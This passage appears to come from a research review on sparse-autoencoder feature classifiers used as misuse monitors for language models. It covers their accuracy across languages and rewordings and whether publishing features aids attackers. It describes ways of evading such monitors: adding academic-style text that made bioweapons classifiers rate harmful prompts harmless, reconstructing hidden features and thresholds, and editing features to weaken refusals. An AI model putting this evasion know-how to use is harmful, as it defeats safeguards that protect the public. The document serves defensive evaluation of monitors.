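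Dugan and colleagues also used their features to investigate why every trained classifier was nearly perfect on a dataset of academic peer reviews. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since a consistent formatting habit may be a fair sign of AI authorship, but formatting would be much harder to defend as evidence that someone wants a biological weapon.

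In an informal check, about half of these carefully filtered labels matched the feature's behaviour almost exactly, while the others were too broad to some degree. To test the explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. Removing features with larger contributions tended to change the score more, but the correlation ranged from 0.36 for some classifiers on general text to 0.81 on peer reviews. A misuse monitor's developer could run the same test on harmless requests, for example by removing academic formatting and checking whether the score rises.

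### Auditing the data or running the monitor?

An unreliable feature does less damage in an audit than in a deployed monitor. Peng and colleagues point out that once people have used a feature to find a possible pattern, they can check for it directly in the data. If the pattern is that only the harmless prompts contain questions, an auditor can count the question marks, and the count will be right even if the feature misses half of them. Nobody makes that second check in a deployed monitor, so a feature that fails to fire can let a harmful request through.

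For this reason, features currently look more useful for auditing training data than for detecting misuse in deployment. A developer could read the 50 or so most influential features, check any suspicions against the training text, correct the data, and then train a linear or attention probe on it. Testing the probe on whole datasets held out of training would show whether the corrections helped, and this step needs no SAE. A detector built from readable features makes more sense when someone has to explain or contest individual decisions and the loss in accuracy is acceptable.

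It is still uncertain how much features add to such an audit. The Anthropic and DeepMind teams reported the flaws they found but couldn't count the ones they missed. A commenter on the DeepMind post notes that SAEs may be no better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Researchers could test this by planting known shortcuts in a misuse dataset and giving three teams the same number of hours to find them. One team would use SAE features, another would use a probe's top-scoring texts, and the third would use word counts.

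## What happens when wording, format or language changes?

A monitor trained on plain English requests will also receive requests in Korean, in text-message shorthand or surrounded by unrelated text. Findings conflict on whether features or raw activations work better for a new language. Adding text around a request can replace about half of the active features, but a classifier built on them usually makes the same decision.

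### Why the language results conflict

The most favourable result for features comes from the bioweapons experiment. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, features had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. The researchers also give one example of changed spelling, a biology student's question about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier labelled the standard English version and a version in heavy shorthand differently. The feature classifier correctly labelled the shorthand version harmless.

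Tillman and Mossing trained classifiers to detect harassment and violence in English passages, then tested them on passages in other languages. Classifiers using max-pooled sparse-autoencoder features generalized less well than a linear probe on the last token. The gap between the two methods was smaller when the change was from single messages to multi-turn conversations.

This comparison was between classifiers that did equally well in English. Features often did better than the probe in English, so they could lose more accuracy in other languages without doing worse than the probe. For example, if features dropped from 0.95 to 0.88 and the probe from 0.90 to 0.88, the two would be equally accurate in other languages.

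Goodfire reports that features beat raw activations at finding personal data in Japanese and in mixed Japanese and English text, but not in English alone. The training and test data came from the same distribution, so this isn't evidence of transfer between languages. The underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't officially support Japanese, so features may help when a model is weak in a language. But the Japanese test also used a different version of the model and a larger dictionary.

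| Study | Test | SAE training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | Translated and encoded biology prompts | 90% biology | Features better than raw activations |
| Tillman and Mossing | Trained on English, tested on other languages | General text and chat | Features worse than a last-token probe with equal English accuracy |
| Goodfire | Trained and tested in the same language or mixture | Different SAEs for different language settings | Features better in Japanese and mixed text, worse in English |

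The test data could explain part of the disagreement. Translating a prompt changes its language but keeps its content, whereas passages collected in different languages may also differ in subject and difficulty. Tillman and Mossing found that some of their classifiers scored higher on the unfamiliar data, and they suggest differences in difficulty as a possible reason. The tasks may also matter, because many scientific terms look similar across languages, while insults usually don't.

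The SAEs' training data may also matter. Anthropic trained its SAEs on extra biology text, which may have made their biological features less dependent on English wording.

Another possible cause is the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the Anthropic experiment understated how well raw activations perform by max-pooling their individual coordinates. An attention probe might have narrowed the gap between 0.90 and 0.96, but the experiment didn't include one.

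### Features that work in only one language

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that depends on English. It detected whether a sentence mentioned a living room with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

A developer would not have spotted the problem from the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms". A language model that ranked eight features by relevance put this one first, so a developer who kept only the most relevant-looking features would have kept it.

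Other features carry over better, especially between related languages. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a rule flagged a text as toxic if any of a few selected features fired on any token. Its F1 score was above 0.90 in English. The same features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They carried over better in Qwen3-8B than in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

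The Qwen Team also selected toxicity features separately in each of 13 languages. European languages tended to share more of these features than distantly related languages, and the overlap was greatest in the models' middle layers. A developer could therefore select new features for each important language instead of relying on English ones. This may not take much data, since a tenth of the labelled examples gave about 99% of the original performance. However, the study did not include a classifier on raw activations, such as a linear probe, so it doesn't show whether one would have lost as much accuracy between languages.

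Gallifant and colleagues compared sparse-autoencoder features with a linear probe, although the probe used only the last token. Classifiers trained on features from English toxicity data had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Using every feature in the dictionary gave the highest scores, but the linear probe's scores varied less. Translating the text into English first did not give better scores than training on the original language.

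### How surrounding text changes the active features

A feature's strength at one token depends on the text before it, so adding a sentence before a request can change the features even if the request stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on 27 public SAEs for eight language models. They changed 1,000 short English prompts in six ways and compared the features at the last token of a phrase that appeared in every version of the prompt.

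| Change | Share of originally active features that became inactive |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text before the prompt | 47% |
| Competing task before the prompt | 49% |
| Added instruction about how to respond | 45% |
| Added label or other format wrapper | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% |
| Substituted words | 13% |

Other features became active in their place. Added context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than small edits did in all 27 SAEs.

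Some of these changes were predictable. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features that changed a lot, usually in the same direction. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time on new versions of the prompt, compared with 76% for random features from the same candidate pool.

### When do these changes cause mistakes?

To find out, Mei and Ma trained one classifier on features from a Gemma 3 4B SAE and another on features from a Llama 3.1 8B SAE. They used 1,800 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from the public safety dataset WildGuardMix. The prompts covered harm in general rather than biological or cyber misuse.

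The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.919 on unchanged prompts, and between 0.906 and 0.938 under the six kinds of change. The changes flipped 4.2% to 9.5% of decisions, enough for an operator to notice.

Mei and Ma explain the flips with each prompt's margin, which measures how far its score is on the correct side of the threshold. For a harmful prompt, the margin is the score minus the threshold. For a harmless prompt, it is the threshold minus the score. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. If feature f has weight w_f and its strength changes by Δ_f, then

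new margin = original margin + y Σ w_f Δ_f

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. This is exact because the classifier is linear and its weights stay fixed.

Suppose that someone adds an unrelated paragraph to a harmful request, and four features change:

| Feature | Weight | Change in strength | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous procedure | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
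| Academic question | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dangerous pathogen | 2.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| List formatting | 0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.2 |

The formatting feature changes most but has no effect, because its weight is zero. If the request's original margin was 1.5, it falls to 0.3 and the classifier still catches the request. If the original margin was 0.8, it falls to −0.4 and the classifier misses the request. The same changes in a harmless request would raise its margin by 1.2, making a false alarm less likely.

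The experiments confirmed that the size of the feature changes is a poor guide to mistakes. A reviewer who checked the 20% of Gemma cases with the largest changes would find about 19% of the errors, roughly the same as by checking at random. Checking the 20% with the smallest original margins would find 69%. If the reviewer chose the 20% by combining the original margin with the measured effect of the changes, they would find 94%.

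Mei and Ma also tested how well they could predict repeated failures. They measured the effect of a change on five versions of a prompt, then tested the classifier on ten others. If it got at least two of the ten wrong, they counted this as a failure. They included only prompts that the classifier had originally judged correctly. The AUROCs for predicting failure were:

| Information used | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
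|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin and about 20 shifting features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin and all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The calculation in the bottom row includes every feature, so it gives the classifier's average margin on the five versions. The result is not very surprising, because it uses the classifier's performance on five versions to predict its performance on ten similar ones. The more notable result is that about 20 features gave most of the same information, although the classifiers used 415 and 862. Restoring these features to their original strengths corrected about 72% of the errors.

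An operator can't use this method directly on live traffic, because they must know whether a prompt is harmful to calculate the margin. It is more useful for testing a classifier on labelled prompts and finding which features make it unreliable. Retraining on altered prompts could help, but choosing the prompts with the largest feature changes did not consistently improve AUROC over choosing them at random.

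The study also doesn't show whether features are more or less robust than raw activations, because it had no linear probe for comparison. Its classifiers used only a single token, and a max-pooled classifier might behave differently because it would also pick up features from the added text.

### What one synonym changes

Replacing a single word can change many of the active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They tested five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. Most of the texts were under 30 tokens long, and one word would probably matter less in a longer request.

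The researchers also tracked five features for each text. No synonym turned off any of the features that were most active on the original text, so the features that changed must have been mainly weaker ones. This is somewhat reassuring if a classifier relies on strong features, although some of the strongest may fire on almost any text and be of little use for detecting harm.

Synonyms also failed to turn on the least active features, but this result means little because many of those features may be unable to fire on any text. When the researchers searched for disruptive one-token edits, they could change the set of active features much more and turn off many individual features.

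### Why overlap isn't accuracy

Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. But they measured how many active features stayed the same, not how often a classifier using those features made mistakes, and the two can be very different.

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and its raw score falls from 0.52 to 0.49. The feature turns off, so it counts as a complete loss in the overlap. If its weight is 1, the classifier's score falls by only 0.52. Another feature with the same weight might fall from 5.0 to 2.0. It stays active, so the overlap doesn't change, but the classifier's score falls by 3.

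In Mei and Ma's tests on Llama, putting a competing task before the prompt changed the selected features about 2.4 times as much as adding punctuation did. Yet the classifier's AUROC was almost the same, at 0.906 and 0.907. The competing task flipped 9.5% of decisions and the punctuation 7.1%.

Some indirect evidence suggests that features that change with wording matter less for classification. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from repeated training runs and found that features appearing in only some runs contributed little to prediction and responded mostly to rare surface forms. If features that change with wording are similar, a classifier could lose many of them without losing much accuracy. But a feature that varies between training runs isn't necessarily sensitive to wording.

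Using raw scores might make a classifier less sensitive to small changes. In the example above, the raw score falls by 0.03, while the thresholded strength falls by 0.52. Tillman and Mossing found raw scores and thresholded strengths about equally accurate but did not test them on reworded text. Raw scores also avoid the competition between features under TopK. In the synonym test, the TopK SAE kept the smallest share of its features, 66%, but it was also the only SAE for a Llama model, so TopK may not be the reason.

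### Why the linear probe had an easier test

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on raw activations, including one to detect harmful prompts. They ran the probes on texts they had edited to change the SAE features. Across models and tasks, the share of examples the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. For harmful prompts, it rose by at most 2.3 points.

The edits targeted the features and not the probes, so the results don't show that linear probes are more robust than features. An edit that turns off a particular feature may barely change the probe's score, while edits chosen to fool the probe might have lowered it much more. The researchers also didn't train a feature classifier to compare with the probe. Such a classifier might have made few mistakes on the same edited texts.

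The probe results show that the activations still contained enough information to identify the original concept. This supports the researchers' claim that the edits changed the features more than they changed the model's overall representation of the text. The results don't establish which kind of monitor would be harder to evade.

### What a fair robustness test would need

Researchers should give every monitor the same language model, layer, labelled requests and access to tokens, as in a fair test of accuracy. To test a change of language, they should translate the same requests, have fluent speakers check the translations, and separately test requests originally written in those languages.

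Tests should change harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On Gemma, added context and wrappers reduced the margins of harmless prompts more than small edits did, and reduced the margins of harmful prompts less. A test with only harmful requests could therefore miss an increase in false alarms. Tests should also keep the threshold used before the change, because AUROC would not reveal extra false alarms caused by a rise in every score.

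Researchers testing deliberate evasion should give testers the same time, number of attempts and information for each monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly recommend putting equal effort into improving the baselines when comparing accuracy. Smith and colleagues tested every monitor on the same unfamiliar jailbreaks, which gives each one the same data but doesn't show what happens when someone targets each monitor in turn.

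It would also help to run every successful evasion against the other monitors, to see whether a combination would catch it.

Finally, testers should check whether the model still gives useful help with the altered requests. Missing a request does little harm if it is so distorted that the model can't answer it. Suppose testers alter 100 harmful requests. Monitor A misses 30, but the model gives useful help with only 5 of those. Monitor B misses 15, and the model gives useful help with 12. Monitor A has the lower detection rate, but fewer of the requests it misses get useful help.

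Li and colleagues used linear probes and the model's own summaries to check whether their edited texts kept their meaning. They did not check whether the model's replies were useful. Anthropic's human red-teaming is a better example because it compared the answers' level of detail with that of answers from an unguarded model. The same comparison would matter for translations and encodings, since a model that gives detailed answers in English may do much worse in Amharic or base64.

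## Does publishing the features help attackers?

Publishing features can help an attacker find a monitor's weaknesses, but in most cases it probably adds little. An attacker who can't see inside the model can't compute the features, and one who runs the model privately can leave the monitor out. Public features matter most when a company offers a monitored service built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The main evidence is one small experiment at Anthropic, in which the people looking for weaknesses had also built the monitor.

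### What a developer can publish

A feature classifier has several parts, and a developer can publish some of them without the others.

| Published part | What it tells an attacker | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | Which features a text activates, if the attacker can also run the model | What the features mean and which ones the monitor uses |
| Labels and example texts | Which concepts the dictionary contains and what sort of text activates them | Which features the monitor uses |
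| List of monitored features | Which features can change the score | Whether each one raises or lowers it |
| Classifier weights and bias | How much each feature raises or lowers the score | How low the score must be |
| Threshold | How low the score must be | Nothing, if the attacker has the rest |

Publishing all of these parts would help attackers mainly by letting them test requests in private. Someone with the parts and the model itself has a working copy of the monitor and can test any number of requests on it. Without a copy, an attacker has to send every test to the real service, where the operator can log it and close the account.

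Labels and example texts take the least skill to use, but they only suggest what to try. The classifier's weights reveal more. A feature with a large negative weight lowers the score whenever it fires, so an attacker who sees the weights can tell which features to try to activate.

### The 900-prompt test

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether reading features could help someone fool their bioweapons classifiers. They randomly chose 300 harmful prompts from the training data, which both the feature classifier and the linear probe rated as very likely harmful. They then chose three short additions using the texts that most strongly activated the academic-formatting feature, and added each one to every prompt to make 900 altered prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all of the altered prompts as very likely harmless.

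For comparison, the team also looked for weaknesses without using features. They took the individual numbers in the raw activations that had the largest weights in the linear probe, read the texts that produced high values, and chose three other additions to the prompts. Both classifiers still flagged the vast majority of these altered prompts as harmful.

The result is concerning because the team used readable features to find a serious weakness that they didn't find with the other method, and the weakness also affected a monitor that doesn't use features. A company that publishes an SAE for its model could therefore make a linear probe on the same model easier to attack.

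However, the comparison favored features. A single number in an activation mixes many concepts, so the texts that raise it may reveal little about what the probe has learned. Ranking texts by the probe's whole score would have been fairer, and Kantamneni and colleagues found their punctuation shortcut this way without an SAE.

The team also had far more information than an outside attacker would. They noticed this feature because they had the classifier's weights, and they could measure how often it fired on harmless text because they had the labelled prompts. An attacker with only a public dictionary would have to pick the same feature out of thousands or more. But an attacker might simply guess this weakness. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues remark that it makes sense for a model to associate academic style with innocuous requests.

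The number 900 also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because all the successful prompts exploited one feature through three additions. The team doesn't report whether the model gave useful answers to the altered prompts.

#### Repairing the flaw

The flaw was in the training data, so the developer could fix it there. In the hypothetical training set from earlier, the feature fires on 20 of 500 harmful prompts and 100 of 500 harmless ones. If the developer added 100 harmful prompts with academic formatting, it would fire on 120 of 600 harmful prompts, or 20%, the same share as for harmless ones. The formatting would then no longer predict the label, and retraining on the new data should help both classifiers. Setting the feature to zero, as the Anthropic team did, can help only the classifier that uses features. The team doesn't report whether the altered prompts still fooled that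 classifier after the change.

Developers can make such repairs before anyone attacks the monitor, and they have weights and data that outsiders lack. But an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the developers missed. Publishing the features is therefore safest after the developers have used them to audit the training data.

### When the model is closed

Users of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.6 see its replies but not its activations. An SAE takes activations as input, so users could not compute any feature's strength from the SAE's weights alone. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs trained on proprietary models are also harder for outside researchers to build on.

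Labels and example texts could still give attackers ideas. Anthropic has already published some for Claude 3 Sonnet, including passages that activate its biological-weapons feature. But those passages show what activates a feature, and an attacker wants a dangerous request that doesn't. The 900-prompt test suggests that a list of features that lower the score would be more useful to attackers.

The labelled training prompts could help attackers even more than the features. A shortcut in the data can affect any monitor trained on it, whether the monitor uses features, raw activations or text, and a person can find some shortcuts just by reading the prompts. A laboratory that keeps its features secret but trains its monitor on well-known public datasets may therefore leave the more useful information available to attackers.

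Attackers also have other methods. Red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in systems built by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the reports of their work don't attribute the jailbreaks to public features. For a closed model, publishing labels might save an attacker some attempts, but the operator could still see each remaining attempt.

### When a service runs an open-weight model

If a company runs an open-weight model as a monitored service, anyone can download the same model and compute its activations. With a public SAE for the right layer, they can also see which features a request activates before sending it to the service. They don't know which features the monitor uses or how much weight it gives each one.

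For some models, an attacker can measure feature activations without running the model on their own hardware. The feature-browsing site Neuronpedia supports Goodfire's SAE for the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. It shows feature labels and example texts, and its programming interface returns the strength of a chosen feature on the user's own prompt or lists the most active features. A model this size needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so users of the site avoid having to get expensive hardware.

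#### Training an SAE instead

A developer who withholds an SAE can't stop others from training one on the same open weights. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours to produce on one consumer graphics card, including the time to collect activations. It covers one layer, has 16,384 features and was trained on about 50 million tokens. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, from an outside developer, covers all 64 layers of a larger model, with each SAE trained on 110 million tokens of code. It also includes lists of selected features with a score for each, though these are meant for speeding up text generation rather than for monitoring.

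These SAEs were trained on far less data than those from large laboratories. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* on 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many as Kroonen AI used. The whole *Gemma Scope* project used more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage. But that produced more than 400 SAEs in the main release, covering every layer of two models and selected layers of a third, and an attacker might need only one of them.

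The paper gives enough detail to estimate the cost of one. Training an SAE with about 131,000 features takes 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so training takes

1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds,

or roughly a day. Collecting the activations costs extra, and storing them for one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. That is a lot for an individual but well within reach of a company or a well-funded group.

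Obtaining labels is not a major obstacle either. *Qwen-Scope* explains that a developer can collect the texts that activate a feature and have a stronger language model summarise what they have in common. Labels produced this way may be unreliable, but many published labels are unreliable too.

An SAE trained by an attacker would not match the operator's exactly, because separate training runs produce partly different features. If the monitor misses requests because of a flaw in the operator's SAE, such as a feature that often fails to fire, only that SAE would be an accurate guide to the flaw. But a shortcut in the training data could show up in many SAEs, or in a linear probe, which doesn't need an SAE.

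Publishing the features saves work for an attacker who uses a hosted service, and it sometimes gives them an exact copy of features they could otherwise only approximate. The benefit is largest for an attacker who has little money or skill but can use a website. An attacker with more resources can usually download the model and avoid the monitored service.

### When the attacker runs the model

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can choose not to install a monitor, so publishing the monitor's features, weights and threshold doesn't help them avoid detection.

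Publishing the SAE may also help attackers edit the model. They might try to weaken features linked to refusal or strengthen those linked to harmful content. This risk exists whether or not anyone uses the SAE for monitoring.

Evidence suggests that SAEs are not the best tool for such editing. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison of ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. An edit computed from average raw activations scored 84.5, while one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two edits used different layers, and changing the language is harmless, so the result may not apply to misuse. But it shows that an attacker could have simpler methods that don't require an SAE.

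Editing features can also make a model's answers worse. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) used editing to make the model describe the Andromeda Galaxy in the style of a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, most of the facts were still correct. At 1.0 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. When the Qwen Team tried to improve a model's reasoning by editing features, it could not produce correct answers to problems that needed several precise steps, although it could easily produce bad behaviour such as endless repetition. An edit might therefore make a model more willing to help with a weapon without making its help any more accurate.

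### Do features carry over between models?

An SAE usually still works after the model it was made for is trained further. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to rebuild activations from the chat version. The base SAEs harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version did. They did less well when judged by how closely they rebuilt the activations, perhaps because they lacked some features specific to chat.

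The *Qwen-Scope* model card similarly advises that SAEs trained on a base model are reasonable to use on later versions in most situations. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own service should therefore assume that public features still describe much of what happens inside the adapted model. Small developers also benefit, because they can build a monitor for their adapted model without training a new SAE.

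Like a probe, an SAE won't work on a model unrelated to the one it was trained on, because the two models' activations follow different patterns. Even if both models have features for dangerous pathogens, the numbers published for one can't be used to measure the feature's strength in the other.

Two monitors may share a weakness even when they don't share features. If two companies train monitors on similar synthetic prompts, both monitors may learn to treat the same style as harmless. The 900-prompt test found a weakness shared by two classifiers, but both monitored the same model and were trained on the same data. A test on several models with different training data would show how much public features for a small open model could help attackers target a large closed one.

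### Can the chosen features and threshold stay secret?

A developer can publish an SAE without revealing which features the monitor uses. This makes an attacker's work harder, though probably not for long.

Hiding the threshold achieves the least, because an attacker can lower the score by more than necessary. If a harmful request scores 5.0 and the threshold is 3.0, an attacker who knows the threshold needs to lower the score by just over 2. An attacker who knows only that the threshold is between 2 and 4 can lower the score by just over 3 and avoid detection wherever it falls in that range. In the 900-prompt test, most scores fell so far that the exact threshold would hardly have mattered.

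The list of features is more worth keeping secret, but an attacker can partly reconstruct it. The monitor uses certain features because they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and anyone with the SAE and some labelled prompts can look for features that do the same. The reconstruction would be imperfect because the features that best separate the two depend on the prompts used. It is not known how much of a real monitor's list an outsider could recover.

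Attackers can also learn from using the service, since each visible refusal shows that a request scored too high. A monitor that passes suspicious requests to a slower classifier instead of refusing them itself reveals less, because the user sees only the final decision. Limits on repeated flagged requests also help, though an attacker with many accounts can get around them.

Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except a key, which its owner can change at will. A misuse monitor has nothing that works as well as a key. Its operator can move the threshold only within a narrow range before there are too many false alarms or missed attacks. Retraining changes the weights, but two accurate monitors trained on similar data are likely to have similar weaknesses. An operator should therefore assume that attackers will eventually learn how the monitor works,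 and test it accordingly.

Keeping the list, weights and threshold private still makes sense, since most outside research doesn't need them. Auditors who do need them can get confidential access. The case for withholding the SAE and its labels is weaker, because they have many other uses and a determined attacker can make substitutes.

### What defenders gain from a release

Much of what is known about the limits of feature classifiers comes from public SAEs. Smith and colleagues used *Gemma Scope* to show that a linear probe did better than a feature classifier on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and Mei and Ma tested 27 public SAEs to see how features change with wording. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's bioweapons experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet because they don't have the model. Without public SAEs, a developer's favourable results would be much harder to check.

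Auditing a particular monitor requires the feature dictionary, the classifier and preferably the classifier's training data. An auditor who knows the features but not their weights can look for missing concepts or misleading labels, but can't tell which shortcuts affect the score.

Public SAEs could also make monitors cheaper for small developers, who would not have to train SAEs themselves. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adapted their SAEs for chat models using real user prompts and the models' own replies. These SAEs may be a better starting point than the earlier chat SAEs that disappointed Smith and colleagues. But a small developer with labelled requests can train a linear probe without any SAE, and on current evidence the probe will usually work at least as well as an SAE-based monitor.

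Features can help with other defences too. The Qwen Team looked for safety-related features that its training examples rarely activated, and generated new examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones reached 77.75% safety accuracy, compared with 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 real examples. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals, at 20.5% compared with 34.5%. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, at 24% compared with 22%. This method could make a safer model less annoying to use, but the results aren't evidence that features help block attacks.

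### What releasers say about misuse

Google DeepMind publishes the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt them if they give credit. The possible uses that McDougall and colleagues list include detecting and fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones, but their paper doesn't discuss whether the release could help attackers.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), also focuses on benefits, such as auditing AI agents and developing defences against jailbreaks. It calls the release the largest of its kind by an AI laboratory, with more than a trillion trained parameters. One illustration shows a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstration is devoted to safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model, so visitors can find them without searching the whole dictionary.

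Goodfire has been more cautious. Before releasing its SAEs, it removed about 30% of the features from the one for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which never fire, so the share removed for safety is smaller, but unknown. McGrath and colleagues say that most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which came from the chat data used to train the SAEs. Safety researchers can ask for the removed features.

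In December 2024, McGrath and colleagues judged that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons, because the models themselves were not capable enough. A developer would have to make this judgement again for a more capable model. Goodfire promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

A monitor for biological misuse needs the features that respond to biological misuse, but a cautious developer is most likely to remove those features from a public SAE. A small company that relies on the public SAE then gets a weaker monitor, while an attacker can train a new SAE on the open weights. Access on request reduces this problem for researchers, but the offer on Goodfire's model card is addressed only to safety researchers.

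Removing every harmful feature is also hard. The public version of Goodfire's larger SAE still contains a feature labeled "provide harmful output" on Neuronpedia. A language model wrote the label, so it may be wrong, and the feature may be no use to an attacker. But if automatic labels are unreliable, a developer who uses them to choose which features to remove will delete some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones.

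Goodfire also filtered user inputs and model outputs on its own hosted service. A company can enforce such measures only while people use its servers. Goodfire has since retired its SAE demo and API, according to a February 2026 note on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Already downloaded copies of the SAEs will keep working.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope*, which covers seven models, addresses misuse most directly. It acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet have sufficient safeguards against misuse. Its terms forbid using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce harmful information, and violators automatically lose permission to use them. These terms may influence companies that care about their legal position, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. Visitors to Neuronpedia's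 *Qwen-Scope* page need to make a special request to run their own prompts, but anyone can download the SAEs and run prompts elsewhere.

Closed laboratories publish quite a lot about their monitors, though less about the models themselves. Anthropic, for example, has published the design of its two-stage system but kept details of the large model in its earlier probe study confidential. Outsiders can't compute these models' activations, so keeping the models closed already provides most of the protection that keeping the features secret would.

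### Testing attackers with and without features

The 900-prompt test compared two ways of finding a weakness, but one team with full access used both. A direct test would give similar attackers different information and measure how much the public features help. It could randomly assign testers to four groups:

| Group | Information |
|---|---|
| A | Access to the monitored service |
| B | The same, plus the model's weights |
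| C | The same as B, plus the SAE, labels and example texts |
| D | The same as C, plus the monitored features and their weights |

Comparing B with C matters most for open-weight models, because attackers can already download the weights. If C did no better than B, withholding the SAE would provide little protection. Comparing C with D would show how much keeping the chosen features secret helps. Testers in B should be free to train their own probes or SAEs, since real attackers could.

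Every group should have the same resources, and an evasion should count only if the model gives a useful answer. To avoid producing dangerous material, researchers could train the monitor to detect a harmless topic that the service treats as forbidden. The test would be somewhat less realistic, because real misuse requests are harder to tell apart from legitimate work.

The test would need many people if it recorded only whether each tester succeeded. If 30% of testers succeed without the features and 50% succeed with them, the researchers would need about 93 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would learn more from each tester by measuring how many requests that person needs, or by giving each person several monitors to attack.

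If most of group C's evasions also worked against a linear probe and a text classifier, publishing the features would be a risk even to companies that don't use them for monitoring.

The test should also include defenders. Two teams, one with the features and one without, could spend the same number of hours repairing the monitor. New testers would then attack both versions. This would show whether the features help defenders more than attackers.
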